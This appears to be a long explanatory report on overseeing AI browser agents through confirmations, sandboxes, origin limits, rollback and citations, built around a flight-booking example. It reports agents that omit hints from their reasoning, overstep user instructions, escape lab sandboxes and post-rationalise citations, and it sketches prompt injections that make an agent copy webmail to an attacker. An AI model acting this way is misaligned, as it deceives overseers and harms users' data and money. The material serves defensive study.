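*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at Anthropic. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured option A. They looked at the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, since a faithful account of the reasoning should then mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

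The researchers also trained models in artificial settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A person who read only the reasoning would have seen an argument for the wrong answer and no sign of why the model chose it.

These hints were artificial, and unfaithful reasoning seems rarer in ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself, and some models wrote plausible arguments for each answer. The researchers classed 13% of GPT-4o mini's pairs as this kind of rationalisation, compared with 0.04% for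 Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

There is also a good argument for reading the reasoning anyway. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that merely justifies an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. A model can easily leave a hint out of its explanation, but intermediate steps are much harder to hide when the model can't solve the task without writing them down. The models tested could hide such steps only with considerable help.

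All three papers tested models that are now more than a year old, and none tested an agent buying something on a website. Their results support using an agent's stated reasons as a lead. If the agent wrote that the fare was refundable, an investigator should look for the page where it might have read that. If it didn't mention a suspicious user review, the review may still have influenced it. Products may also show only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out details the model wrote down.

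### What a confirmation request covers

According to Parker, Chrome asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or leave the step to the user.

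Checking a web address against a list gives the same answer every time, but recognising that a button completes a purchase is harder because websites label and arrange their buttons differently. Google's help page says that Gemini "aims to" ask before it submits forms, changes the user's data, schedules events or sends messages, and lists buying something without permission among the agent's possible mistakes. A user who receives no request therefore has only weak evidence that the agent did nothing important.

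OpenAI separates access to a site from approval of an action. By default, the cloud browser asks before it opens a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI does not recommend. Under all of these settings, ChatGPT still asks the user to confirm a booking or payment. When it uses site tools, it also asks for confirmation immediately before sharing sensitive information, and tells the user what it will send, where and why. It does this even if the user has already approved the website or the task.

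The timing of an approval request matters because an early approval covers less than it may seem to. A user may approve a sound plan, such as "find a refundable fare under 200 euros and book it", and the agent may then select the wrong fare. Only an approval request made after that selection could reveal the mistake.

The content of the confirmation request matters even more. OpenAI's July guide told users to check the website, the recipient, the reservation details, the price and the proposed action before they confirmed. The flight user, reading on a phone, could have checked all of these and still approved the wrong ticket if the request did not include the refund rules. If the agent writes the request itself and has confused "changeable" with "refundable", it may describe the ticket as refundable, and the user will then approve a ticket that does not exist. Showing the booking page's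 own fare conditions next to the agent's description would give the user a chance to notice the difference.

### Whether people notice mistakes

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how 248 participants oversaw an agent on six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied how involved participants were in each stage. The agent could work well when the plan was good and users took part in the execution where necessary. But users easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely looked plausible.

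This is a problem for products that ask users to review a plan at the start. A plan is short and easy to read, but a bad one may contain the same sensible-looking steps as a good one. The study used a simulation, so participants were not risking their own money. People might read more carefully before a real payment, but they might also be more hurried.

Longer logs of an agent's actions do not necessarily help users check its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants found the usual record of its actions cumbersome to check. With a new interface the researchers designed, participants found errors faster in question-answering tasks and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

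More confidence without more accuracy is a worrying result for designers of work logs, because a clearer display could persuade the flight user that the booking was correct without making the wrong fare easier to spot. Users had difficulty partly because their idea of a correct answer could change as they went along, and because the agent made assumptions they had not considered. A log that lists only clicks does not bring such assumptions to the user's attention, but an entry such as "treated 'flexible' as meaning refundable" might do so.

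Similarly, human readers missed most of the falsified coding records in a test by Dai and colleagues. Those readers were looking for tampering, while the flight user was looking for an agent's mistake, but both tasks require a person to notice something wrong in a long list of mostly normal steps.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests less attentively as they become more frequent. Asking users to approve every action becomes impractical when an agent does many tasks. If each task produced a hypothetical three requests, a subscriber who used all 200 of the daily tasks in Google's AI Ultra plan would receive 600 requests a day, and reading each for ten seconds would take 100 minutes.

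Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of these requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show that users have stopped reading them. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how many of the approved actions users should have refused.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, interprets users' behaviour more favourably. New users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every step to stepping in when they see a problem. This approach works better for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, than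 for a payment.

Microsoft's principles for Windows agents include the security goal that users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. Read literally, that would require an approval for every click. In practice, Microsoft lets users choose for each agent whether it can always open their common folders, must ask every time, or may never open them. A user who always allows access will see fewer requests but won't be warned when the agent opens a folder it does not need.

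Software can also decide which actions need a person's attention. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to check actions and block those that seem to exceed what the user wanted. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, this check missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The 17% figure comes from a small sample, but it suggests that users who rely on the check will sometimes not hear about an action they would have refused.

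*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype for web tasks that takes a similar approach. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take control of the browser while it works. The developer labels each type of action as always, never or possibly needing the user's permission. For actions that possibly need it, a language model judges whether the particular action could be hard to reverse. Scrolling down a page would not trigger a request, but a click might, depending on what the button does.

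In one experiment, Magentic-UI worked alone on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and other tools, and answered 30.3% of them correctly. With help from a simulated user who had extra information about the tasks, it answered 51.9% correctly. It asked for help in 10% of the tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of those. A few well-chosen questions can therefore improve an agent's results. But the simulated user was a language model, so the experiment could not measure whether people read each request more carefully when they receive fewer of them.

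## Sandbox modes and what they contain

Users miss some of an agent's mistakes even when the product displays them clearly. A sandbox mode limits in advance the damage an agent can do, so it can work even when nobody is watching. Companies use "sandbox" for several different arrangements, though, and a product that offers one may lack the others.

| Kind of sandbox | How it works | Harm it contains | Harm it leaves |
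|---|---|---|---|
| Machine isolation | The agent runs in a container, a virtual machine or a separate account | Damage to the user's files and programs | Whatever the agent does on websites |
| Session isolation | The agent's browser has none of the user's cookies or logins | Theft from the user's accounts and actions taken in them | Purchases and messages that need no login, and misuse of details the user gave the agent |
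| Site limits | The agent may read or act on certain sites only | Leaks to unrelated sites and actions on them | Mistakes and attacks on the permitted sites |
| Rehearsal | The agent works on a preview, a draft or a simulated service | Bad actions that the rehearsal reveals | Anything that goes differently on the real site |
| Reversal | Someone undoes the action afterwards | Changes that the user can still take back | Payments, messages and disclosures that nobody can recall |

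The flight booking could go wrong in at least three ways. The agent could buy the non-refundable fare by mistake. An attacker could hide an instruction in a customer review that leads the agent to open the user's webmail and copy a message into a form on the attacker's site. Or the agent could download a file labelled as the fare rules that deletes documents on the user's laptop. The wrong fare is the hardest to contain because the user asked the agent to buy a ticket on that site.

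### A separate machine or account

A virtual machine has its own operating system. A container shares the host computer's operating system but gives the programs inside it access only to selected files and network connections. A container usually starts faster and needs less memory than a virtual machine, but a flaw in the shared system may let a program escape. A separate user account needs even fewer resources. The agent runs on the same system as the user's programs, and ordinary file permissions keep it out of the user's folders.

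Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced separate Windows accounts for agents in Copilot Actions and the agent workspace, a contained area where an agent can work while the user does something else. The workspace runs in its own Windows session, so the agent has its own desktop and a limited view of the user's desktop. Agents must also carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so Windows can block any that misbehave.

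The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the PC. Microsoft says a separate session is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine.

The user can still let the agent read and change files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos, where many people keep almost all their important files. The agent can also open folders that all signed-in users can open and, by default, use any app installed for all users.

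In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, a toolkit for software developers. The developer writes a policy that limits what an agent can reach, and Windows enforces it. The preview was to offer two levels of containment:

- Process isolation restricts the files and network domains available to code that the agent writes and runs. GitHub's command-line coding agent already uses it.
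- Session isolation separates the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, and runs it under a distinct account. The "session" here is a Windows session, so this does not remove the user's website logins.

The first release of session isolation supports only non-interactive sessions, so an agent that has to operate a visible desktop by clicking would probably need a later version.

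Microsoft also plans to add micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines for riskier work. It cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. In 2026, test environments at leading AI laboratories failed to contain their agents. Microsoft already sells companies Windows 365 for Agents, which runs an agent on a disposable cloud PC.

In the flight booking, a separate account would protect the laptop from the malicious download, except for any folders the user had opened to the agent. If the user had shared Documents so that the agent could read a passport scan, the download could still delete everything there. Machine isolation would not prevent the wrong purchase, because the booking site receives the same payment whichever account or virtual machine it comes from. Isolation would protect the webmail only if the sandboxed browser was not signed in to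 it.

### A browser without the user's logins

OpenAI's former browser, Atlas, let users run its agent in logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that in this mode the agent used no existing cookies and could enter the user's online accounts only with specific approval. OpenAI offered the mode to reduce the risk that an attacker who got past its other safeguards could reach the user's data or act as the user.

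Logged-out mode would work well against the hidden instruction in the review. An agent that obeyed it and opened the webmail site would find only a login form. Because the cookie that opens the mailbox is missing, this protection works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

Running the agent without a login would do less to prevent it from buying the wrong fare. Many booking sites sell tickets to guests, so the agent can still buy one if it has a card number. It would not have the passenger details stored in the user's account, so the user might include a name, date of birth and passport number in the request. The agent could then encounter a hidden instruction to enter these details on another site.

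Atlas had separate rules that covered the malicious download. Its agent could not download files, install extensions, run code in the browser or access other apps and files on the computer.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

An agent can be restricted in where it uses the user's logins. Browsers already apply the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one origin from reading a page on another. But an agent can carry data across this boundary by reading one page and typing what it read into the next. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that existing browsers with agents frequently violated the policy, even when nobody was attacking them.

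A browser cannot simply forbid this, because it is often what the user wants. Copying a departure time from a booking site into an online calendar moves data between origins in the same way as a theft does. The limits therefore have to depend on the task. In Chrome, Google's design for this is called Agent Origin Sets, and Parker describes how it works:

1. The planning model, which reads webpages and chooses the actions, proposes the origins it needs.
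2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so text on a page cannot influence it directly.
3. Chrome puts each approved origin in one of two sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones.
4. Chrome withholds content from all other origins, including frames embedded in a permitted page.
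5. If the agent wants to open a new origin, or a page moves to one by itself, a model checks whether it is relevant.

Chrome also checks web addresses that the model composes and allows only known public ones. Without this check, an attacker could make the agent open an address containing the user's passport number, then read the number in the server's log.

For the flight booking, the gating function might sort the origins like this:

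| Origin | Set | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The two booking sites | Read-writable | The agent can search, fill in forms and pay |
| The airline's fare rules | Read-only | The agent can check the refund conditions |
| An advertiser's embedded frame | Neither | The model does not receive the advertisement |
| The user's webmail | Neither | The agent cannot open the mailbox |

The messages would be safe even though the user was signed in to webmail in the same browser. The hidden instruction could still make the agent post the user's phone number in a public review on the booking site, because that origin is read-writable. The sets also wouldn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong fare there.

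Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. Parker described it in December 2025, before Google released auto browse, but did not explain how it treated pages that the agent only needed to read. With a single set, either the agent must also be allowed to click and type on such a page, or the page must remain outside the check. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes Chrome as limiting agents to relevant origins, but does not mention separate sets for reading and writing.

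### The User Alignment Critic

Chrome also checks individual actions. After the planning model proposes one, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, evaluates whether it serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and sends the planning model the reason so that it can propose a different one. After repeated failures, Chrome can return control to the user.

The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the unfiltered page, so an attacker cannot influence it by writing instructions on a website. If a hijacked agent tried to open the user's webmail while booking a flight, the Critic should detect that the action was unrelated to the booking.

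But the Critic also can't read the fare conditions, because they are on the page. Parker does not specify what the metadata include. If they amount to "click 'Select' on the booking site", the action will seem to match the task whether or not the fare is refundable. A checker that read the page could check whether the fare is refundable, but an attacker could then put text on the page to manipulate the checker too.

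### How far seven browsers differed

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), a University of Washington study, compared seven browsers with built-in or added agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test websites and gave each agent the same tasks on them, using the versions available in late January and early February 2026. They examined what each agent read, what it could do on a page, and whether it carried information from one site to another through its chat history.

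The table gives some of their results. Atlas appears twice because they tested it with and without its agent mode.

| Browser | Read embedded content from another site | Read tabs from other sites | Typed into a page when asked | Read a masked password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | If logged in |
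| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The agents that readily typed into pages were also the ones that read embedded content from other sites. At the other extreme, when the user clicked "Summarize page", Firefox sent the model the main page's text without any embedded frames. Edge was inconsistent, since its agent apparently received nothing from embedded frames but freely read other tabs. Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts inside pages, because it is an extension with access to all sites.

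The researchers also showed, on one of the browsers, that a malicious page could use the agent to get around the separation between sites.

The results show what each agent did, but not always why. Firefox's agent could not read embedded frames because the browser never sent them. Atlas without agent mode sometimes included such content in early experiments but later stopped, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model was declining to use it. If so, no sandbox was keeping the content out, since a cleverer instruction might get the model to use it. Several other entries marked "No" are uncertain for the same reason.

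Chrome's result seems to conflict with Parker's design, in which the browser hides unrelated embedded content from the model. Google shipped a simpler version first, which could explain the difference. The gating function might also have classified the frame as relevant because the researchers had asked about the page that contained it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome and consider Brave, Edge and Firefox more limited but more secure. A University of Washington news article calls Firefox AI Mode the least risky browser in the test and the most limited. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work through gifts. The products may have changed since early 2026.

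One remedy is to enforce the boundary in the browser itself. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which applies the same-origin policy to the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser. They report that SOPGuard enforced the policy effectively, kept the agent useful and slowed it only slightly. They tested it in only one browser, so their results don't show how well it would work in the commercial products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined.

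### Rehearsing an action

A rehearsal shows what an action would do before it takes effect. An email program can save a draft for the user to read before sending. An online shop may show a final review page before it charges the card. In both cases the agent can do most of the work without committing the user to anything.

For the flight, the agent could fill in every form, stop at the review page and leave the payment to the user. The user could then read the fare conditions, if the page displays them. Even this rehearsal has some real effects, because the site has received the passenger's details. The price may also rise or the last seat may sell while the user decides.

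A simulated service avoids such effects. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a language model to simulate the agent's tools. If the agent sends an email, the model writes a plausible response from the email service, and nobody receives the email. Developers can use this before release to test whether an agent takes risky actions. These tests could reveal that an agent tends to confuse "changeable" with "refundable", but they would not check one user's booking on a live site.

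Later researchers used simulation during the task itself. *WebSynthesis* describes a "simulate-before-act" approach, in which a model predicts the result of each possible action before the agent chooses one. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) follows this approach. Its model predicts the next page for each candidate action, and a judging model assesses the predicted results. If the judging model finds none suitable, it gives its reasons to the agent, which proposes new actions.

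*WebSynthesis* (2025) points out a weakness: all this depends on how realistic the predictions are. A realistic prediction can also leave out the detail that matters. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026), people judged 3,000 predictions from ten open models and found 86.1% plausible. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly predicts that a software update will install but does not mention that it comes from an unverified source. Similarly, "the site will confirm a booking for 189 euros" would be accurate for the flight but would leave out any information about refunds.

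Hu and colleagues also tested whether the models could decide when to carry out an action, when to ask the user and when to block it. One model let unsafe actions through in only 0.08% of cases, but it recognised none of the cases in which it should have asked, and it strongly tended to block actions. Such a safeguard might prevent an agent from buying the wrong tickets but also block purchases the user wants.

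### Why the live web is hard to rehearse on

Most websites don't offer visitors a test mode. A payment company may give developers a test version of its service that accepts fake card numbers, but a passenger cannot switch an airline's website into that mode. An agent booking a flight has to use the real site, where pressing "Pay" charges the card.

A copy of the site may behave differently from the real one. Prices and available seats change constantly, and a site may show different offers to signed-in customers. In the flight example, the form reloaded and the agent had to select the fare again. A simulated site might never reload the form, so an agent that gets that step wrong on the real site could pass every rehearsal.

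An agent can safely practise searches on a live site because they change almost nothing. It can't test payments and messages by trying them once, because the user can't take back an email after the recipient has read it, and only the seller or the bank can return a payment. The user most needs a rehearsal of the payment, but the agent has nowhere to practise it.

### Undoing an action

*GoEX* (2024) proposed "post-facto validation", in which the agent acts first and the user then checks the result and rolls it back if it is wrong. Its system, GoEx, combines this undo function with limits on the damage an action can do. The approach is attractive for users who don't read confirmation requests carefully, because a result may be easier to judge than a list of proposed steps, but it requires that someone can undo the action.

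*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The user, or the agent on the user's behalf, must already be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

The flight meets only the first condition. The user knows that before the purchase there was no booking and the account held 189 euros more. But they cannot get the money back without the seller or the bank, and the airline has already received the passenger's details and assigned a seat.

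The remaining option is compensation, an action that makes up for the first one without restoring everything. For example, a buyer who cancels a refundable ticket gets money back, perhaps minus a fee, but the airline has still seen the passenger's name. The agent chose the non-refundable fare, so the user lost the refund option they had asked for.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read data to R4 for tools whose effects are hardest to reverse. R4 includes tools meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if the sender can later delete the stored message.

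| Class | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| R0, which covers reading | 333 |
| R1, which requires exact restoration | 31 |
| R2, which allows a limited difference afterwards | 18 |
| R3 | 39 |
| R4 | 115 |

Of the 203 tools outside R0, 57% are in R4. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and the collection is not a sample of the tools agents use most. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. Only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, so the draft may overstate what users can undo.

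Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after a later writer had edited it, which erased the later writer's work along with the agent's change. A method that compared the versions kept both writers' changes when they affected separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve.

The classes can also help decide when an agent should ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under one rule, once the agent had read something, any action that could send data outside counted as R4 unless the destination was on an approved list. This rule would have paused the agent before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule, which required approval before actions that wrote data, would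 have done so in 18.

The 11 additional cases all depended on treating a visit to a webpage as a possible way to send data out. Chrome's check on URLs composed by the model guards against the same danger. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests and the simpler one 1,895, or about 1.6 per run for each, so knowing which actions are reversible did not reduce interruptions for the user.

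### Compensation and rollback since GoEx

Several later systems borrow the saga, a method from 1980s database research for long, multi-step tasks, in which each step has a matching action that compensates for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes how SagaLLM, a 2025 system, writes these actions when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that an "Undo Agent" can reverse.

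Suppose the agent books a flight and then finds that every hotel is full. A saga would cancel the flight. The user gets the money back if the ticket is refundable, but with a non-refundable ticket the cancellation may succeed technically while the user loses both the seat and the 189 euros. A log entry that read "compensation completed" would be misleading in that case.

Returning the agent to an earlier saved state creates another risk. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent holds from the changes it has made in the world. Restoring the agent's memory to a point before the payment does not reverse the payment. The agent then has no memory of paying and may buy a second ticket.

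*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses two systems for this problem. ACRFence keeps a record of irreversible effects and consults it after a restoration. Planarian saves the local state and records compensating actions for changes made elsewhere. Neither removes the need to check what outside services have already done. If the recorder missed the payment, a later audit would be incomplete, and the restored agent would have no warning against paying again.

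Rollback mechanisms are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works related to long-running agents and found only 27 that offered any way to roll back changes.

### What an agent loses without logins

ChatGPT's cloud browser illustrates the main trade-off. When it launched in July 2026, it worked only on public pages, and tasks stopped if they required signing in or making a payment, according to OpenAI. This version could have found a 189-euro fare but could not have bought the wrong ticket. The user would still have had to book the flight, which was the job they wanted to delegate.

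OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August. Voorhees tried it the next day and described the results in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* (2026). The feature did not work in Safari on his Mac, and some websites blocked his attempts to log in. On an iPhone, he signed in to two sites, one of them after solving several puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. The agent then collected the data he wanted. He found this useful but thought logging in was still too frustrating.

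The cloud browser starts without the user's existing logins, so the user can sign in only to the booking site, and not to webmail or the bank. If the agent followed a hidden instruction on the booking site, it could then access only that account. This is a sensible compromise between logged-out mode and full access, although the agent can still make mistakes on the booking site, such as buying the wrong fare.

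The protection can weaken with use because the cloud browser saves each login for later tasks. Someone who uses it to book flights, pay bills and answer messages may eventually be signed in to most of their important accounts there. OpenAI lets users clear the data for individual sites, which restores the separation, but they then have to sign in again for the next task.

OpenAI also lets users give up the separation for convenience. The built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own logins, but OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when it can use an existing login there. The company's Chrome extension can read and act on sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn with the user's login, International Business Times Australia reports. The extension spares a user who wants to book a flight and email the itinerary to a colleague two logins, but it also restores mailbox access to an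 agent that is reading customer reviews.

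## Citation overlays and whether the cited source supports the claim

None of the sandboxes would have stopped the agent from choosing the wrong fare. But the user might have noticed the mistake before paying if the approval request had linked the word "refundable" to the fare conditions on the booking site. Citation overlays provide such links. Researchers have mainly tested them in AI search tools and research agents, which answer questions and cite webpages. The results give some idea of how well similar links would work for purchases.

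### How software attaches a citation

An AI system can attach citations in three ways:

- The model writes them as part of its answer. A program finds relevant pages, numbers them and gives them to the model with an instruction to cite a page after each statement. The model may then write the wrong number, or a web address that does not exist.
- The system returns exact passages from documents that a developer supplied. Software divides the documents into short passages and ties each claim in the answer to one or more of them.
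- A second step adds the citations afterwards. The model writes its answer first, and a program then searches for pages that support it.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that returns the exact passages Claude cites. For example, if a developer supplies the text "Changes are permitted. This fare is non-refundable.", the software splits it into two sentences. If Claude answers that the user cannot get a refund, the answer comes with the second sentence, the document's number and the sentence's position, from character 23 to character 51 (counting from 0). For a PDF, the position is a page range. If the developer divides a document into blocks, which can be any size, the position is the block number.

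Anthropic states that the feature cites only documents and locations that the developer supplied, which rules out invented links. But Claude could still cite a real passage, such as "Changes are permitted", to support a false claim that the ticket is refundable.

Some claims may have no citation. Anthropic advises developers who extract facts from a document to check that each fact has at least one citation, because its citation feature does not guarantee this. If a developer asks only for structured data in JSON, the response may contain few or no citations.

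### From the citation to the passage

The user normally sees a small number or an underlined phrase. If a citation gives character positions, the software can open its copy of the document and highlight the cited sentence. Page numbers identify only the page of a PDF, but Anthropic's feature also returns the quoted text, so the software can search the page for it.

A link to a live webpage can include the first and last words of the cited passage, in what is called a text fragment. A browser that supports text fragments scrolls to the passage and highlights it. If the browser can't find the words, it opens the page as usual.

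*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes an example of a link that led to a specific passage from the wrong source. Google's Gemini answered a question about fires in Los Angeles and attributed a statement to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but the link led to a passage on the website of NPR, an American broadcaster. A user who clicked on it would at least have noticed the mismatch quickly.

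Links to general pages are much harder to check than links to specific articles. Suspilne, the Ukrainian broadcaster, reported that assistants sometimes cited a front page or a page that lists articles on a topic. A user would then have to guess which article the assistant was citing.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later studies have built on. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

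Suppose a research agent compares flights in ten sentences with 12 citations. A person checks them and finds that nine good citations fully support six of the sentences. Two more sentences have three irrelevant citations between them, and the last two sentences have no citations.

Recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

Precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations = 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75

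A tool that cited every page on the Internet after each sentence would have high recall, but its precision would be terrible. A tool that cited only the one sentence it could easily support would have perfect precision and low recall. To reward tools that do well on both, Liu and colleagues also calculate the harmonic mean of the two, called F₁:

F₁ = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ (0.75 + 0.6) ≈ 0.67

A citation may support only part of a sentence. For example, the sentence "The ticket costs 189 euros and includes a cabin bag" might cite one page for the price and another for the bag. Liu and colleagues count both citations as supporting, because together they cover the whole sentence. If a third cited page contained both facts, only that page would count. If no cited page mentioned the bag, the sentence would lack full support and none of its citations would count.

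Liu and colleagues expect a citation for every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one, because what seems obvious to one reader may not to another. A remark that Paris is in France therefore counts as much toward the scores as a statement of the refund rules. The flight report could score 0.6 for recall with the refund claim among the four unsupported sentences.

Neither score tests whether the source is right, so a citation to a mislabelled fare would still count as supporting the claim.

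### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model also relied on that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

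Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for citing a document that the model did not use to produce its answer. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then find a supplied document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model did not rely on the document, and a reader cannot distinguish it from a citation that is both. Citations found in a second step, after the model has answered, cannot show what the model relied on, even if they support the answer well.

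The researchers tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents:

1. They gave the model questions that people had typed into Google, each with five passages from Wikipedia, and saved its answers with their citations.
2. They took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage, where it stood without context and supported nothing.
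3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The model repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the researchers checked those cases for the false citation. When they had altered a random passage, the model cited it in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for passages the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

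These results show that the model often cited a passage merely because it contained the right words. They are weaker evidence that it had answered from memory, although Wallat and colleagues describe up to 57% of citations as post-rationalised. The model might have treated a passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" as real evidence. The researchers also acknowledge that the added text could have changed how the model reached its answer, and call for tests on more models.

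They propose another test, which they did not run. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, a model that relied on that fact should change its answer or turn to other evidence. For the flight, an investigator could replace "non-refundable" with "refundable" in a saved copy of the fare page and run the task again. If the agent described the fare the same way both times, it probably did not rely on that wording. Because a model's answers vary, the investigator would have to run each version several times.

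A user who only wants to know whether a ticket is refundable needs a correct citation, but it doesn't have to be faithful. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know why the agent chose the ticket and whether it would make the same mistake on another site. Wallat and colleagues argue that it also matters in law and medicine, where readers can struggle to judge whether a complicated document supports a claim. For an investigator, a citation is therefore a lead to check, much like the agent's stated reasoning.

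### Measurements since 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search tools (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had people check the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected this was because some tools copied closely from webpages, which made the citations accurate but often filled the answer with irrelevant text.

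They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not offer in-line citations at the time. By 2025, OpenAI's and Google's assistants cited sources, and several companies offered agents that wrote long research reports.

Some later tests found that many links did not even lead to the right page. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight tools in February 2025 by giving each one excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited an address that led to an error page.

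The researchers had chosen excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the task was reasonable. But few people use a chatbot to find where a paragraph came from, and the test did not measure whether a source supported a claim.

In a test closer to everyday use, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day in September 2025 for the five most important news events in Quebec, with the specific address of at least one article for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, the chatbots gave him 839 addresses, but only 311 led to an actual article. In 142 of those 311 cases, the article matched the chatbot's summary. This was one person's assessment of news from one province, though checking whether a link works takes little judgement.

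In the much larger EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists assessed 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. These problems include sources that don't support the claim, missing sources, and false or unverifiable statements about where information came from. One broadcaster, Finland's Yle, called many of the references "ceremonial citations", which suggest thorough research but don't support the claims.

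The rate of significant sourcing problems varied widely between products. Gemini had them in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers.

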